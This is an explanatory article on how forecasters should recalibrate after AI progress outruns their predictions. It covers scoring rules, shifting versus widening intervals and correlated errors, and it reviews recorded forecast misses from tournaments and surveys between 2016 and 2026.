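# How Forecasters Should Recalibrate After Being Badly Surprised by AI Progress

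## What a forecasting miss is, and the ways to respond to one

AI forecasting means putting probabilities on future events in artificial intelligence, such as the best system's score on a test next year, the revenue of the leading laboratories, or the date by which machines will do a given kind of work. Forecasters include machine learning researchers, economists, hobbyists who enter online tournaments, and superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accuracy in those tournaments. Many of their questions concern benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to score AI systems.

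Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, described the first results of a forecasting contest he had commissioned. AI systems did so much better than expected that the results fell in the far right tail of the forecasters' predictions. An outcome that far out in the tail is a miss. After a miss, a forecaster can revise the estimate that failed, revise her estimates on related questions, or become less certain, either about that one question or about everything. The right choice depends on why the forecast failed, which is rarely clear from one failure.

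### Forecasts, intervals and scores

Nora, an invented forecaster, writes down three predictions in January. She expects the best AI system to solve 40% of the problems on a mathematics benchmark due in June and 60% of the tasks on a coding benchmark due in December. She also expects 20% of businesses to use AI every day by December.

A single number like 40% doesn't show how sure Nora is. Her forecast distribution is the full set of probabilities she gives to the possible outcomes, here a bell curve with its peak at 40%. Few people can write out a whole curve, so organisers often ask for a 90% interval, the range the forecaster says will contain the outcome nine times in ten. Nora's intervals are 25% to 55% for mathematics, 45% to 75% for coding and 14% to 26% for business use. Carlini (2025) collected such intervals from his readers on 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030.

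Calibration is the match between a forecaster's stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A well-calibrated forecaster's 90% intervals miss the outcome about one time in ten. A forecaster whose 90% intervals never miss is making them too wide.

Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. Foster and Hart (2023) give the example of a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster announces 100% and 0% on alternate days and is always right. Another announces 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, the second because it rains on half the days, but only the first helps people decide when to take an umbrella. The second forecaster's predictions lack what statisticians call sharpness, which is how tightly a forecast concentrates its probability. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, state the goal as "the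 sharper the better, subject to calibration".

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into one number that reflects both qualities. The logarithmic score is the simplest:

S = ln p

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave to what then happened. A perfect forecast scores 0, and any other forecast scores below 0. Nora's interval leaves 5% for a mathematics result above 55%. If the result is above 55%, she scores ln 0.05, or −3.0, while a more cautious colleague who gave it 20% scores −1.6. If it stays below 55%, Nora scores −0.05 and her colleague −0.22. Her extra confidence gains her 0.17 when she is right and loses her 1.39 when she is wrong, so it improves her average score only if results above 55% occur less than about one time in nine.

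Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if a forecaster can expect her best score by stating the probabilities she believes. The logarithmic score is proper, so a forecaster cannot expect to improve her score by exaggerating her confidence or by hedging.

### Why one miss is ambiguous

In June the mathematics result comes in at 70%, fifteen points above the top of Nora's interval. A result that high had about a 1 in 2,000 chance under her bell curve.

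A miss could be bad luck. A good forecaster's 90% intervals should miss one time in ten, so a result of 57% would have been no cause for alarm. Thorarinsdottir's statistics lectures, *Forecast evaluation I* (2021), note that nobody can assess calibration from one forecast and one outcome. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey in which the median forecast for a coding benchmark was 88% and the best score was 80.9%. The post looks for a cause, allows that the miss might be random chance, and suggests that forecasters as a group should not change much because of it.

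One chance in 2,000 is harder to put down to luck, unless Nora has made thousands of forecasts and is now looking only at the worst of them, as people do. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) simulated 10,000 outcomes and compared two forecasters. One made the best possible use of the available information, and the other, an "extremist", added 2.5 to each of the first one's forecasts. Over all the cases, the good forecaster's average error was 0.64 and the extremist's was 2.51. But on the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist looked better, with 1.16 against 1.35. Similarly, someone who always predicts a leap in AI can look wise after one happens, so a fair test also includes the years without a leap.

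Nora's centre may also have been biased, perhaps because she assumed that progress would continue at last year's pace when it had already sped up. Or her centre may have been sensible but her interval too narrow, because she underestimated how much one year can differ from another. In Nonrival's *Learning from forecasts that don't turn out well*, Don Moore, who wrote a book on confidence, says that people's confidence in their forecasts usually exceeds their accuracy because things happen that they never thought to consider.

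The June result doesn't show whether Nora's centre was too low or her interval too narrow. If she had moved her curve up by fifteen points, her interval would have been 40% to 70%. If she had kept her centre at 40% and doubled the width, it would have been 10% to 70%. Either way, the 70% result would have been at the top edge, which one outcome in twenty should exceed. The shifted curve makes that result twice as likely, because it spreads its probability over half the range. But a factor of two is weak evidence, and Nora's prior opinion about her own habits could easily outweigh it.

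Finally, the question may have been a poor one. The benchmark problems might have leaked into the systems' training data, in which case the 70% score partly reflects memorization. The survey that Epoch AI reviewed also had flawed questions. One asked about a category of risk that OpenAI dropped from its safety framework during the year, so the question had no answer. Another, on the combined revenue of three AI companies, gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion that was months out of date, when the true figure was about $6.4 billion. The outdated figure explains some of the miss but not most of it. Epoch AI calculated that even from the right starting point, the fastest growth that many respondents had in mind would have given $19.2 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

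A forecaster who wants an excuse can nearly always find a flaw of this kind. In its advice on reviewing missed forecasts, the RAND Forecasting Initiative warns against blaming one specific factor that nobody could have predicted, because allowing for the unexpected is part of the job.

### Four ways to revise

In June, Nora's coding and business forecasts are still open. She has also made a tentative forecast for a new and harder mathematics benchmark, due in December, using the same figures as for the old one, 40% with an interval of 25% to 55%. She can now shift a forecast by moving its centre, or widen it by keeping the centre and spreading the probability over a larger range. She also has to decide on transfer, meaning how far the miss on mathematics should change her other forecasts.

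The table gives the centre and interval of each forecast, in per cent. The last two columns show the penalties each forecast would receive in two hypothetical December scenarios. In one, AI progress has sped up, and the results are 68% for mathematics, 78% for coding and 21% for business use. In the other, the June result was a fluke, and the results are 36%, 50% and 21%.

| Nora's response | New mathematics benchmark | Coding benchmark | Business use | Penalty if progress sped up | Penalty if June was a fluke |
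|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave everything alone | 40 (25–55) | 60 (45–75) | 20 (14–26) | 392 | 72 |
| Shift mathematics only | 55 (40–70) | 60 (45–75) | 20 (14–26) | 132 | 152 |
| Shift related forecasts too | 55 (40–70) | 66 (51–81) | 21 (15–27) | 72 | 172 |
| Widen mathematics only | 40 (10–70) | 60 (45–75) | 20 (14–26) | 162 | 102 |
| Widen everything | 40 (10–70) | 60 (30–90) | 20 (8–32) | 144 | 144 |

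The penalties come from the interval score, a proper scoring rule that Gneiting and Raftery recommend for interval forecasts. For a 90% interval, the score is the interval's width plus 20 for every unit by which the outcome falls outside it, and lower is better. Nora's June forecast scored 330, with 30 for its width and 300 for missing by fifteen points.

When Nora shifts her related forecasts, she moves coding by six points and business use by only one. Epoch AI observes that scores on mathematics, computer-use and coding benchmarks tend to rise together, perhaps because they reflect one underlying capability. Business use also depends on budgets, habits and regulation, and a mathematics result is little help in predicting those. Both numbers are guesses here, but probability theory has a formula for calculating them.

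The figures are invented, and different December outcomes would change the order of the rows, but they show how much each mistake matters. Doing nothing works best if June was a fluke and by far the worst if it was not, while shifting everything related does the opposite. A forecaster who shifts too little will also miss in the same way again. That happened in Steinhardt's contest, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). By the second year the machine learning researchers had improved their calibration, while the superforecasters still underestimated benchmark progress.

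Widening every interval gives Nora a penalty of 144 in either December, double that of the best response. It feels humble and protects her against her next surprise, but it makes her forecasts less precise on every question, including those where nothing was wrong. If her original 90% interval for coding was right, the doubled one will contain the outcome 99.9% of the time. Anyone planning around business use now has to work with a range of 8% to 32% because her forecast for a mathematics test missed.

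In a simulation of 10,000 forecasts, Gneiting and colleagues compared a forecaster who knew the current conditions with one who ignored them and gave the same broad distribution every time. Both forecasters' 90% intervals held about 90% of the outcomes, so they would have looked equally good on calibration alone. But the informed forecaster's intervals were narrower, at 3.29 units wide against 4.65, and her average logarithmic penalty was lower, at 1.41 against 1.75.

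Widening is still right when misses are frequent enough. Doubling the width of the mathematics interval adds 30 points to Nora's penalty each round, while a fifteen-point overshoot adds 300. The wider interval therefore lowers her average penalty if overshoots of that size happen in more than one round in ten. She needs more than one result to know how often they happen.

### What a longer record can show

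A single miss can't show whether a forecaster's central estimates are biased or her intervals are too narrow, but averaging several errors in two ways can. Signed error is the outcome minus the forecast, so Nora's June error is +30. Absolute error drops the sign. Suppose that four of her earlier forecasts on mathematics had errors of +12, +9, +15 and +4. The signed and absolute errors both average 10 because every outcome was above her forecast. Her centre is biased, and she should shift it upwards. Now suppose that the errors were +12, −9, +15 and −14. The signed errors average only +1, while the absolute errors average 12.5. Shifting her centre would not help, but if her intervals allowed only for errors of about five points, they were too narrow and she should widen them.

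The US Congressional Budget Office uses the average signed error of its forecasts to look for bias and the average absolute error to judge accuracy (CBO 2023). Most of its forecasts of output growth, unemployment and inflation have signed errors that average close to zero, but its forecasts of interest rates and wage growth have been too high on average. The average absolute error also helps show whether a new miss is unusual. CBO (2026) reported that two of its projections of federal revenue, excluding customs duties, had missed by 4% and 2% in the same direction. It also reported that its past projections had an average absolute error of 6%, so neither miss was unusual by that standard.

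A forecaster who gives intervals or full distributions can learn more about her calibration than averages show. For each resolved question, she records the percentile of her forecast where the outcome fell, then plots how often each percentile came up. A calibrated forecaster gets a roughly flat chart. Gneiting and colleagues explain that outcomes heaped at both ends suggest distributions that are too narrow, a hump in the middle means they are too wide, and a slope towards one end means bias.

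Hamill (2001), in *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts*, warned weather forecasters that even a flat chart can come from unreliable forecasts. Nora's chart could also mislead her if she pools unlike questions. If she is always too low on benchmarks and always too high on business use, she needs to shift those forecasts in opposite directions, but the combined chart will have heaps at both ends and lead her to widen them instead. She should draw a separate chart for each type of question, even though each will hold fewer results.

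A forecaster with a long record can measure how much to widen their forecasts. Gneiting and Raftery took 16,015 records of sea-level pressure forecasts for the Pacific Northwest. The typical error was 3.30 millibars, but the forecasting system's spread implied only 2.13. They multiplied the spread by various factors to find the one with the best average score. The best factor was 2.41 under the logarithmic score and 1.62 under another proper scoring rule, which penalizes forecasts less when the outcome falls far out in the tail. So even with thousands of results, the right amount of widening depended on how much a very large miss should count.

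AI forecasters have far fewer than 16,015 results, and the few they have often share a cause. If benchmark scores tend to rise together, one strong new model can push the mathematics, coding and computer-use results above their forecasts in the same December. Those three misses are then little more evidence than one. Nora would learn more if a result came in above her forecast once in each of three separate years.

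## How large the AI misses were, and which way they pointed

The recorded forecasts of AI progress that were later checked come from a handful of tournaments and surveys, the oldest from 2016. Forecasts of benchmark results were mostly too low, sometimes by a very wide margin. On other questions, forecasters greatly underestimated the revenue of AI companies but overestimated public worry about AI, the number of research papers and clean energy technology.

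### Contests and surveys from 2016 to 2022

The longest series is a survey of machine learning researchers that AI Impacts conducted in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to the *FAQ* on its methods. Planned Obsolescence's *Language models surprised us*, a 2023 blog post, compares the first two rounds with what happened. The 2016 respondents were reasonably well calibrated overall, but games and robotics advanced more slowly than they expected, while language and programming advanced faster. They expected AI to write simple sorting programs in Python around 2026, but it did so in 2021. The mid-2022 respondents thought it would be years before AI could write an essay for a high school history class, but ChatGPT could do so when it came out a few months later.

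The best-known miss came from Steinhardt's contest. In August 2021 he asked professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind, who earn money for accurate probabilities, what the best scores on four benchmarks would be in June 2022. One benchmark was MATH, a set of problems from high school mathematics competitions. The best system at the time scored about 7% on it. The forecasters' central estimate was 12.7%, and they thought a score above 20% was extremely unlikely, but the best system in June 2022 scored 50.3%.

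They also underestimated progress on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, forecasting 57% when the best system got 68%. Video recognition improved somewhat faster than they expected. Robustness here means correctly classifying images altered to fool the system. Accuracy on that task was somewhat below their forecast of 70.4%, so even in this contest one of the four forecasts was too high.

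The size of the MATH miss depended heavily on when one paper came out. Planned Obsolescence points out that the winning result came from a language model called Minerva, whose developers published on June 29, one day before the deadline. Until then the published record was about 7%, so if the paper had appeared two days later, the 12.7% forecast would have been too high.

That doesn't excuse the forecasters, because the capability existed either way. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, for a separate forecast of MATH. Samotsvety gave only about a one in four chance that the best score would be above 50% by 2026, but AI passed that mark in 2022. Hypermind's interface limited how wide a distribution its users could enter, which may explain part of their miss, but Samotsvety worked without that limit.

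*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that forecasts in the contest's 2023 round were too low again. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, close to the expert level of 89.8%.

The misses were less one-sided across a larger set of questions. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, commissioned 111 questions on AI progress from the forecasting site Metaculus, with deadlines from six months to more than six years away. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 that had resolved by June 2023. Overall, the outcomes fell evenly across the percentiles of the crowd's forecasts, as they should if the crowd has no bias.

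The spread was even because opposite biases cancelled out. Prieto sorted the questions into four categories and found that the crowd had underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated both computing power and the number of papers on AI topics. The crowd's forecasts of economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, were slightly too high, but chance could explain the difference.

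Some of the overestimates are weak evidence about AI. One computing question concerned a ranking of the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run physical simulations. The number of new papers over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on the growth of the field. Most of the questions also came due before ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released or very soon after. Even so, the crowd's accuracy was poor. Its average logarithmic score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all such questions on the site. A forecaster who spreads her probability evenly over the allowed range scores zero.

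### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts. They answered 172 questions on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to persuade one another. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the scores.

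Four of the outcomes concerned AI capabilities. Subject experts had given a 21.4% probability to the score AI reached on MATH, 25% to its score on MMLU, and 43.5% to its score on QuALITY, a reading comprehension test. Superforecasters had given these scores 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%. AI systems also achieved a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which experts had given a probability of 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%. Across all four outcomes, the average probability was 24.6% for experts and 9.7% for superforecasters.

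Forecasters in the same tournament, by contrast, greatly overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

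The typical member of each group did not beat either of two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median may have done slightly better than assuming no change, but it did not beat the trend. This favours trend lines, though one would not have helped on MATH in 2022, when the published record stayed flat until the day Minerva's paper appeared.

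The institute had hoped that short-run results would show whose long-run views to trust, but they didn't. It sorted participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of each long-run risk, including extinction, were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* argues that a person can be well calibrated on whether a system will pass 90% on MMLU by a given year but badly calibrated on when machines will match human general intelligence, because the second question is vague and distant and nobody has seen one like it resolve. The review also cites Armstrong and Sotala's analysis of 95 predictions about the arrival of advanced AI, in which the experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts and like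 past predictions that had already failed.

### Forecasts made since late 2024

The survey that Epoch AI reviewed was run by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, which asked readers around the start of 2025 to forecast AI progress by the end of that year. The 421 respondents were mostly junior AI professionals, and they were unusually bullish, with half expecting machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their benchmark forecasts were close. They forecast a best score of 40% on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, and the actual best was 40.7%. On RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks where 1 is the level of human experts, they forecast 1.1 and the result was 1.13.

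Survey respondents forecast a score of 60% on OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, but the actual score was 72.6%. They missed by more on Cybench, a set of professional hacking exercises, where they forecast 62% and the best system scored 82%. Epoch AI read the few dozen written explanations and found two likely causes. Some respondents had not extended the existing trend, and many thought laboratories would be reluctant to publish high hacking scores.

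Part of this success came from good timing. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and o3 raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 275 of the 413 people on the leaderboard answered after the announcement. Here too, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well on short-run forecasts as those who expected them later.

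The same respondents did worse on events outside the benchmarks. They forecast that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion, roughly half the actual $30.4 billion. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could help someone make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and OpenAI did raise it. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but only about 0.6% did.

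Panels with more conventional members forecast benchmark scores less accurately. The Forecasting Research Institute's *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced a monthly survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the general public. In its fourth round, in November and December 2025, the median expert expected AI to score 14% on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% just after the survey closed, five years ahead of the median forecast, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

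That miss looks less dramatic given the size of the test. A reader commented under the institute's post that it had only 15 problems. At the time of the survey, the four best models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones, or 20%. GPT-5.2 solved five, and the two extra problems added 13 percentage points. The direction of the error is still clear, because the leading models kept improving.

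FrontierMath gives a cleaner comparison because two groups forecast it within months of each other. In August 2025, Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who sits on the panel, predicted that the best score would be 32% by the end of 2026. This was higher than most of the panel's forecasts (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). AI Digest's readers had already correctly forecast 40% for the end of 2025. By September 2026 the best score was 94%, which Todd had expected around 2030.

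The next forecasts were soon out of date as well. In April and May 2026 the panel forecast the time horizons that METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, would measure. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a system completes at a given success rate, here 80%. All three groups expected the time horizon to reach between 3 and 3.5 hours by the end of the year, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that METR measured Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours 6 minutes before the survey closed. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026*, a forecaster writes that the prediction they made in January for METR's 50% time horizon was clearly too low by early March.

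The largest miss, measured in years, comes from AI Impacts, which asked more than 1,000 researchers in December 2024 when AI would solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. According to Todd, the median answer was about 2054. VentureBeat reported that the previous year's respondents had said 27 years, or about 2050. OpenAI's AI seems to have solved the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow in September 2026, about 28 years before the 2054 median, though Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by December 2027.

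A few forecasters were too bullish. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025, described superintelligent AI arriving within about three years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that its measurable predictions for 2025 had come true at about 65% of the forecast speed, an estimate they later raised to 75%. For example, the scenario forecast that the best system would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, by the middle of 2025, but the actual score was 74.5%. The scenario underestimated revenue, however. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion. The scenario also forecast $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

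### Work and public life

The clearest error in the opposite direction was about productivity. In early 2025 METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced open-source programmers did 246 tasks on code they knew well. METR chose at random which tasks they could use AI for. The programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and economists and machine learning researchers whom METR consulted expected a cut of nearly 40%. The tasks took 19% longer with AI. Afterwards the programmers still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%.

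Sixteen people working on familiar code are a small and unusual sample, and the tools have changed a great deal since. When METR repeated the exercise with newer tools, its estimates pointed towards time savings, but it reported in early 2026 that it could not rely on them because many programmers no longer wanted to take on tasks they might have to do without AI. The original miss still stands for early 2025, when people were too optimistic about tools they used every day.

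Forecasts of how much people use AI were somewhat low. Most of the institute's panel expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and Todd puts the real figure at 5.7%. Most forecasters expected no large effect on output or employment by late 2026, and Todd judges that they were right.

*Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) finds a similar divide in longer scenarios. Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021) correctly described chatbots that turn into agents, and models that write notes to themselves as they reason. It also predicted a surge of AI propaganda and an internet split into ideological camps, but neither happened to anything like the extent described. *AI 2027* predicted that China would centralize its AI laboratories by mid-2026, but they still compete with one another. These are one person's judgements of loosely worded predictions, so they carry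 less weight than a scored question, but they agree with the survey result on public concern.

### How wide the intervals were

A forecast can be far off and still be calibrated if the forecaster said how unsure she was, but few did. In late 2024, Carlini asked his readers 30 questions, requesting only a 90% interval for each, and found the intervals too narrow before any outcome was known. One question asked what share of human participants the best AI system would beat in a programming contest. The intervals overlapped so little that no result could fall inside more than half of them, when about 90% should have contained it.

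Carlini's readers could give ranges as wide as 0 to 100. Some were 90% confident that the valuation of the leading AI companies was between $300 billion and $500 billion. Others gave unemployment ranges that excluded 4%, which was about the US rate at the time. Carlini reports the same overconfidence on all the questions, both among people who expected AI to transform everything and among people who expected it to fizzle out. His readers had no money at stake and may have answered in a hurry, so their intervals were probably narrower than a careful forecaster's would be.

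The Metaculus tournament, which did offer prizes, had a similar pattern on one side of the distribution. When the crowd's forecast was too optimistic, the outcome was more likely to fall below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. For a calibrated forecaster, outcomes would fall between the 10th and the 50th four times as often as below the 10th. Among Todd's formal forecasts for the expert panel, three outcomes are inside his interval, or on course to be, and two are far above it.

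### The errors side by side

The table lists the forecasts where both the prediction and the outcome have a clear number. A positive signed error usually means that progress was faster than forecast. Hydrogen is the exception, because a higher cost means slower progress. Where a row has two figures, the first is for superforecasters and the second for experts.

| Kind | Question and forecasters | Forecast | Outcome | Signed error | Progress or change |
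|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | MATH, June 2022 (Hypermind) | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 points | Faster |
| | MMLU, June 2022 (Hypermind) | 57% | 68% | +11 points | Faster |
| | Cybench, end of 2025 (AI Digest) | 62% | 82% | +20 points | Faster |
| | OSWorld, end of 2025 (AI Digest) | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 points | Faster |
| | FrontierMath, end of 2025 (AI Digest) | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 points | As forecast |
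| | SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 (AI Digest) | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 points | Slower |
| | LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems, 2026 (panel experts) | 14% | At least 33% | At least +19 points | Faster |
| Revenue | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 (AI Digest) | $16bn | $30.4bn | +$14.4bn | Faster |
| | OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90bn | $100bn by July | +$10bn so far | Faster |
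| Adoption and productivity | Work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 (panel) | 4% | 5.7% | +1.7 points | Faster |
| | Programmers' time saved, early 2025 (METR's trial) | 24% | −19% | −43 points | Slower |
| Public opinion | Americans naming technology as top problem, end of 2025 (AI Digest) | 2% | 0.6% | −1.4 points | Slower |
| Non-AI technology | Cost of green hydrogen per kg, 2024 (2022 tournament) | $4.50; $3.50 | $7.50 | +$3; +$4 | Slower |
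| | CO₂ captured from air in 2024, million tonnes (2022 tournament) | 0.32; 0.60 | 0.01 | −0.31; −0.59 | Slower |

Odds are a fairer way to compare benchmark misses than percentage points, because the same gap in points means more near the top or bottom of the scale. Todd says one of his own mistakes was not appreciating that a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. On OSWorld, the odds that the best system would solve a task were 1.8 times what the forecasters expected, a miss of 12.6 points. On SWE-bench Verified, the odds were lower than expected by a factor of 1.7, a miss of 7.1 points. Measured in odds, the two misses were about the same size in opposite directions. On MATH, the odds were seven times what the Hypermind forecasters expected.

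The table also leans towards underestimates for reasons unrelated to forecasters' judgement. If someone predicts a score of 14% for December 2026 and AI passes it in January, the forecast counts as too low at once, but a forecast that is too high can't be counted as wrong until the deadline. The Olympiad question entered the 2022 tournament's results because AI won gold. If AI had failed in 2025, the question would still be open and the superforecasters would not yet have received any credit for their 2.3%. A forecast near the bottom of a benchmark's scale can also be far too low but not far too high, and organisers like to choose benchmarks that current systems fail.

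### Whether the errors move together

Three groups of forecasters who answered several kinds of question at the same time showed no general bias towards expecting slow change, so a miss on a mathematics test is not by itself a reason to speed up every other forecast. Comparing one group's answers across topics is the best test for such a bias because it holds the people and the date fixed. The superforecasters and experts of 2022 underestimated AI progress and overestimated progress in climate technology. Metaculus's crowd underestimated benchmark results and overestimated computing power and paper counts, and the difference was statistically significant. AI Digest's readers underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern.

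Forecasts for different benchmarks tend to miss in the same direction, with exceptions such as SWE-bench Verified and the robustness test. Revenue misses have pointed the same way as benchmark misses in both years with forecasts, but the two are only loosely linked. AI Digest's readers got FrontierMath almost exactly right but forecast half the actual revenue, while *AI 2027* overestimated coding scores and underestimated revenue. A forecaster could not have worked out the revenue miss from the size of the benchmark miss alone. The evidence on productivity and public opinion is one trial and one poll question, which is too little to support any rule, though neither gives a reason to think that a surprise on benchmarks carries over to either area.

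The table also has far more rows than separate surprises. Hypermind's forecasters and those in the 2022 tournament both missed on MATH and MMLU, partly because of the same run of language models. Most of the later entries, from Cybench to the Olympiad, stem from the reasoning models that began with OpenAI's o1 and o3 in late 2024. Todd traces his slow forecasts largely to one judgement, made in early 2025, when nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. He often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one, so when the new trend held, those forecasts were all too low. A generous count gives perhaps three or four separate episodes for benchmarks and two year-ends for revenue, both involving the same companies.

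How strongly the four AI outcomes in the 2022 tournament favour the experts over the superforecasters depends on whether the outcomes were independent. If they were, the probability of all four is the product of the individual probabilities, about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters and 1 in 500 for the experts, so the evidence favours the experts by 65 to 1. If a single speed-up produced all four, so that whenever the least likely one happened the others did too, the joint probability is the lowest of the four, 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts, and the ratio falls to less than 4 to 1. The true ratio is somewhere between these, but it can't be determined from the tournament's data.

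## What probability theory says one surprise should do to other forecasts

After the mathematics result came in 30 points above her forecast, Nora guessed that she should raise her coding forecast by six points and her business forecast by one. Probability theory can replace both guesses with a calculation. How far she should shift her forecasts depends on how closely her errors on different questions are correlated, and how much she should widen her error bars depends on how sure she is of them.

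### Forecasts with known error bars

A normal distribution, or bell curve, is determined by its centre and its standard deviation, a measure of spread. About 90% of the probability lies within 1.645 standard deviations of the centre. Nora's interval for mathematics extends 15 points either side of 40%, so her standard deviation is 15 ÷ 1.645, or 9.1 points. Her standard deviation is also 9.1 points for coding, and 3.6 points for business use.

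Her 30-point miss in June was therefore 3.3 standard deviations. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose the result had been about 67%, making the miss 3 standard deviations.

Measure each error in its own standard deviations, and call the mathematics error m and the coding error c. Before any results arrive, each averages 0 and has a standard deviation of 1. Their correlation, r, is the average value of m × c. It is 1 if the two errors are always equal, 0 if they show no tendency to rise and fall together, and negative if one tends to rise when the other falls. Now split the coding error into a part that follows mathematics and a remainder:

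c = r × m + e

The remainder e is uncorrelated with m. The variance of a quantity is the square of its standard deviation, and the variances of uncorrelated parts add up. The variance of c is 1 and the variance of r × m is r², so the variance of e must be 1 − r². When the June result fixes m at some value z, only e is still unknown, and the coding forecast becomes:

new centre = r × z

new spread = √(1 − r²)

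Suppose the correlation r in the transfer formula is 0.6 for coding and 0.1 for business use. A miss of 3 standard deviations then shifts the coding forecast by 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 standard deviations and the business forecast by 0.3. The coding forecast's spread shrinks to √(1 − 0.36) = 0.80 of its old size, and the business forecast's to 0.995. The coding forecast moves from 60% to 76%, with an interval of 64% to 88%. The business forecast moves from 20% to 21%, with an interval of 15% to 27%.

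Nora's one-point guess for business use was about right. Given the actual 30-point miss, her six-point guess for coding would be right only if the correlation were 0.2.

The second formula does not contain z, so a miss of three standard deviations narrows the coding forecast exactly as much as a result that lands on target. Cook (2026), in *Does additional data always reduce posterior variance?*, makes the same point about estimating an unknown average from normal data. An unlikely observation moves the estimate further than a likely one but reduces the variance by the same amount.

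The formula makes Nora more confident about coding just after she was badly wrong, because it assumes her error bars are correct. Under a normal curve, a result that high has a probability of about 1 in 740, and the formula treats it as a rare chance event that is informative about coding. Most people in her position would instead suspect that the error bars were wrong.

### Forecasts with doubtful error bars

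Suppose Nora admits she may have misjudged her spreads, and that the true spread for every forecast is her stated one times the same unknown multiplier. Averaging over the possible multipliers turns her normal curve into a Student-t distribution, which has a similar shape but fatter tails. The distribution's degrees of freedom, v, reflect how sure she is of the multiplier. With v = 4 she is quite unsure, and with v = 30 the curve is close to normal.

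A useful way to read v is as the number of past errors that her error bars rest on. If she had v past errors, measured in units of her stated spread, and the spread was right on average, their squares would average 1. The new miss adds one more square, z². The average of all v + 1 squares is then (v + z²) / (v + 1), and since spread is the square root of variance, she should multiply every spread by:

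√((v + z²) / (v + 1))

Ding (2016) proves in *On the Conditional Distribution of the Multivariate t Distribution* that this factor is exact, correcting a textbook's wrong conclusion. The shift is the same as in the normal case. The degrees of freedom rise by one because Nora now has one more error to learn from.

For z = 3 and v = 4, the factor is √(13/5), or 1.61. For v = 30 it is √(39/31), or 1.12.

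| Nora's doubt about her spread | Coding: shift | Coding: spread | Business use: shift | Business use: spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (normal) | 1.8 | 0.80 | 0.3 | 0.995 |
| Slight (v = 30) | 1.8 | 0.90 | 0.3 | 1.12 |
| Large (v = 4) | 1.8 | 1.29 | 0.3 | 1.60 |

All figures are in units of each forecast's original spread. The shifts depend only on the correlation, so they are the same in every row. Doubt about one's own error bars changes only the spreads. It widens the business forecast more than the coding forecast, even though the business forecast barely shifts.

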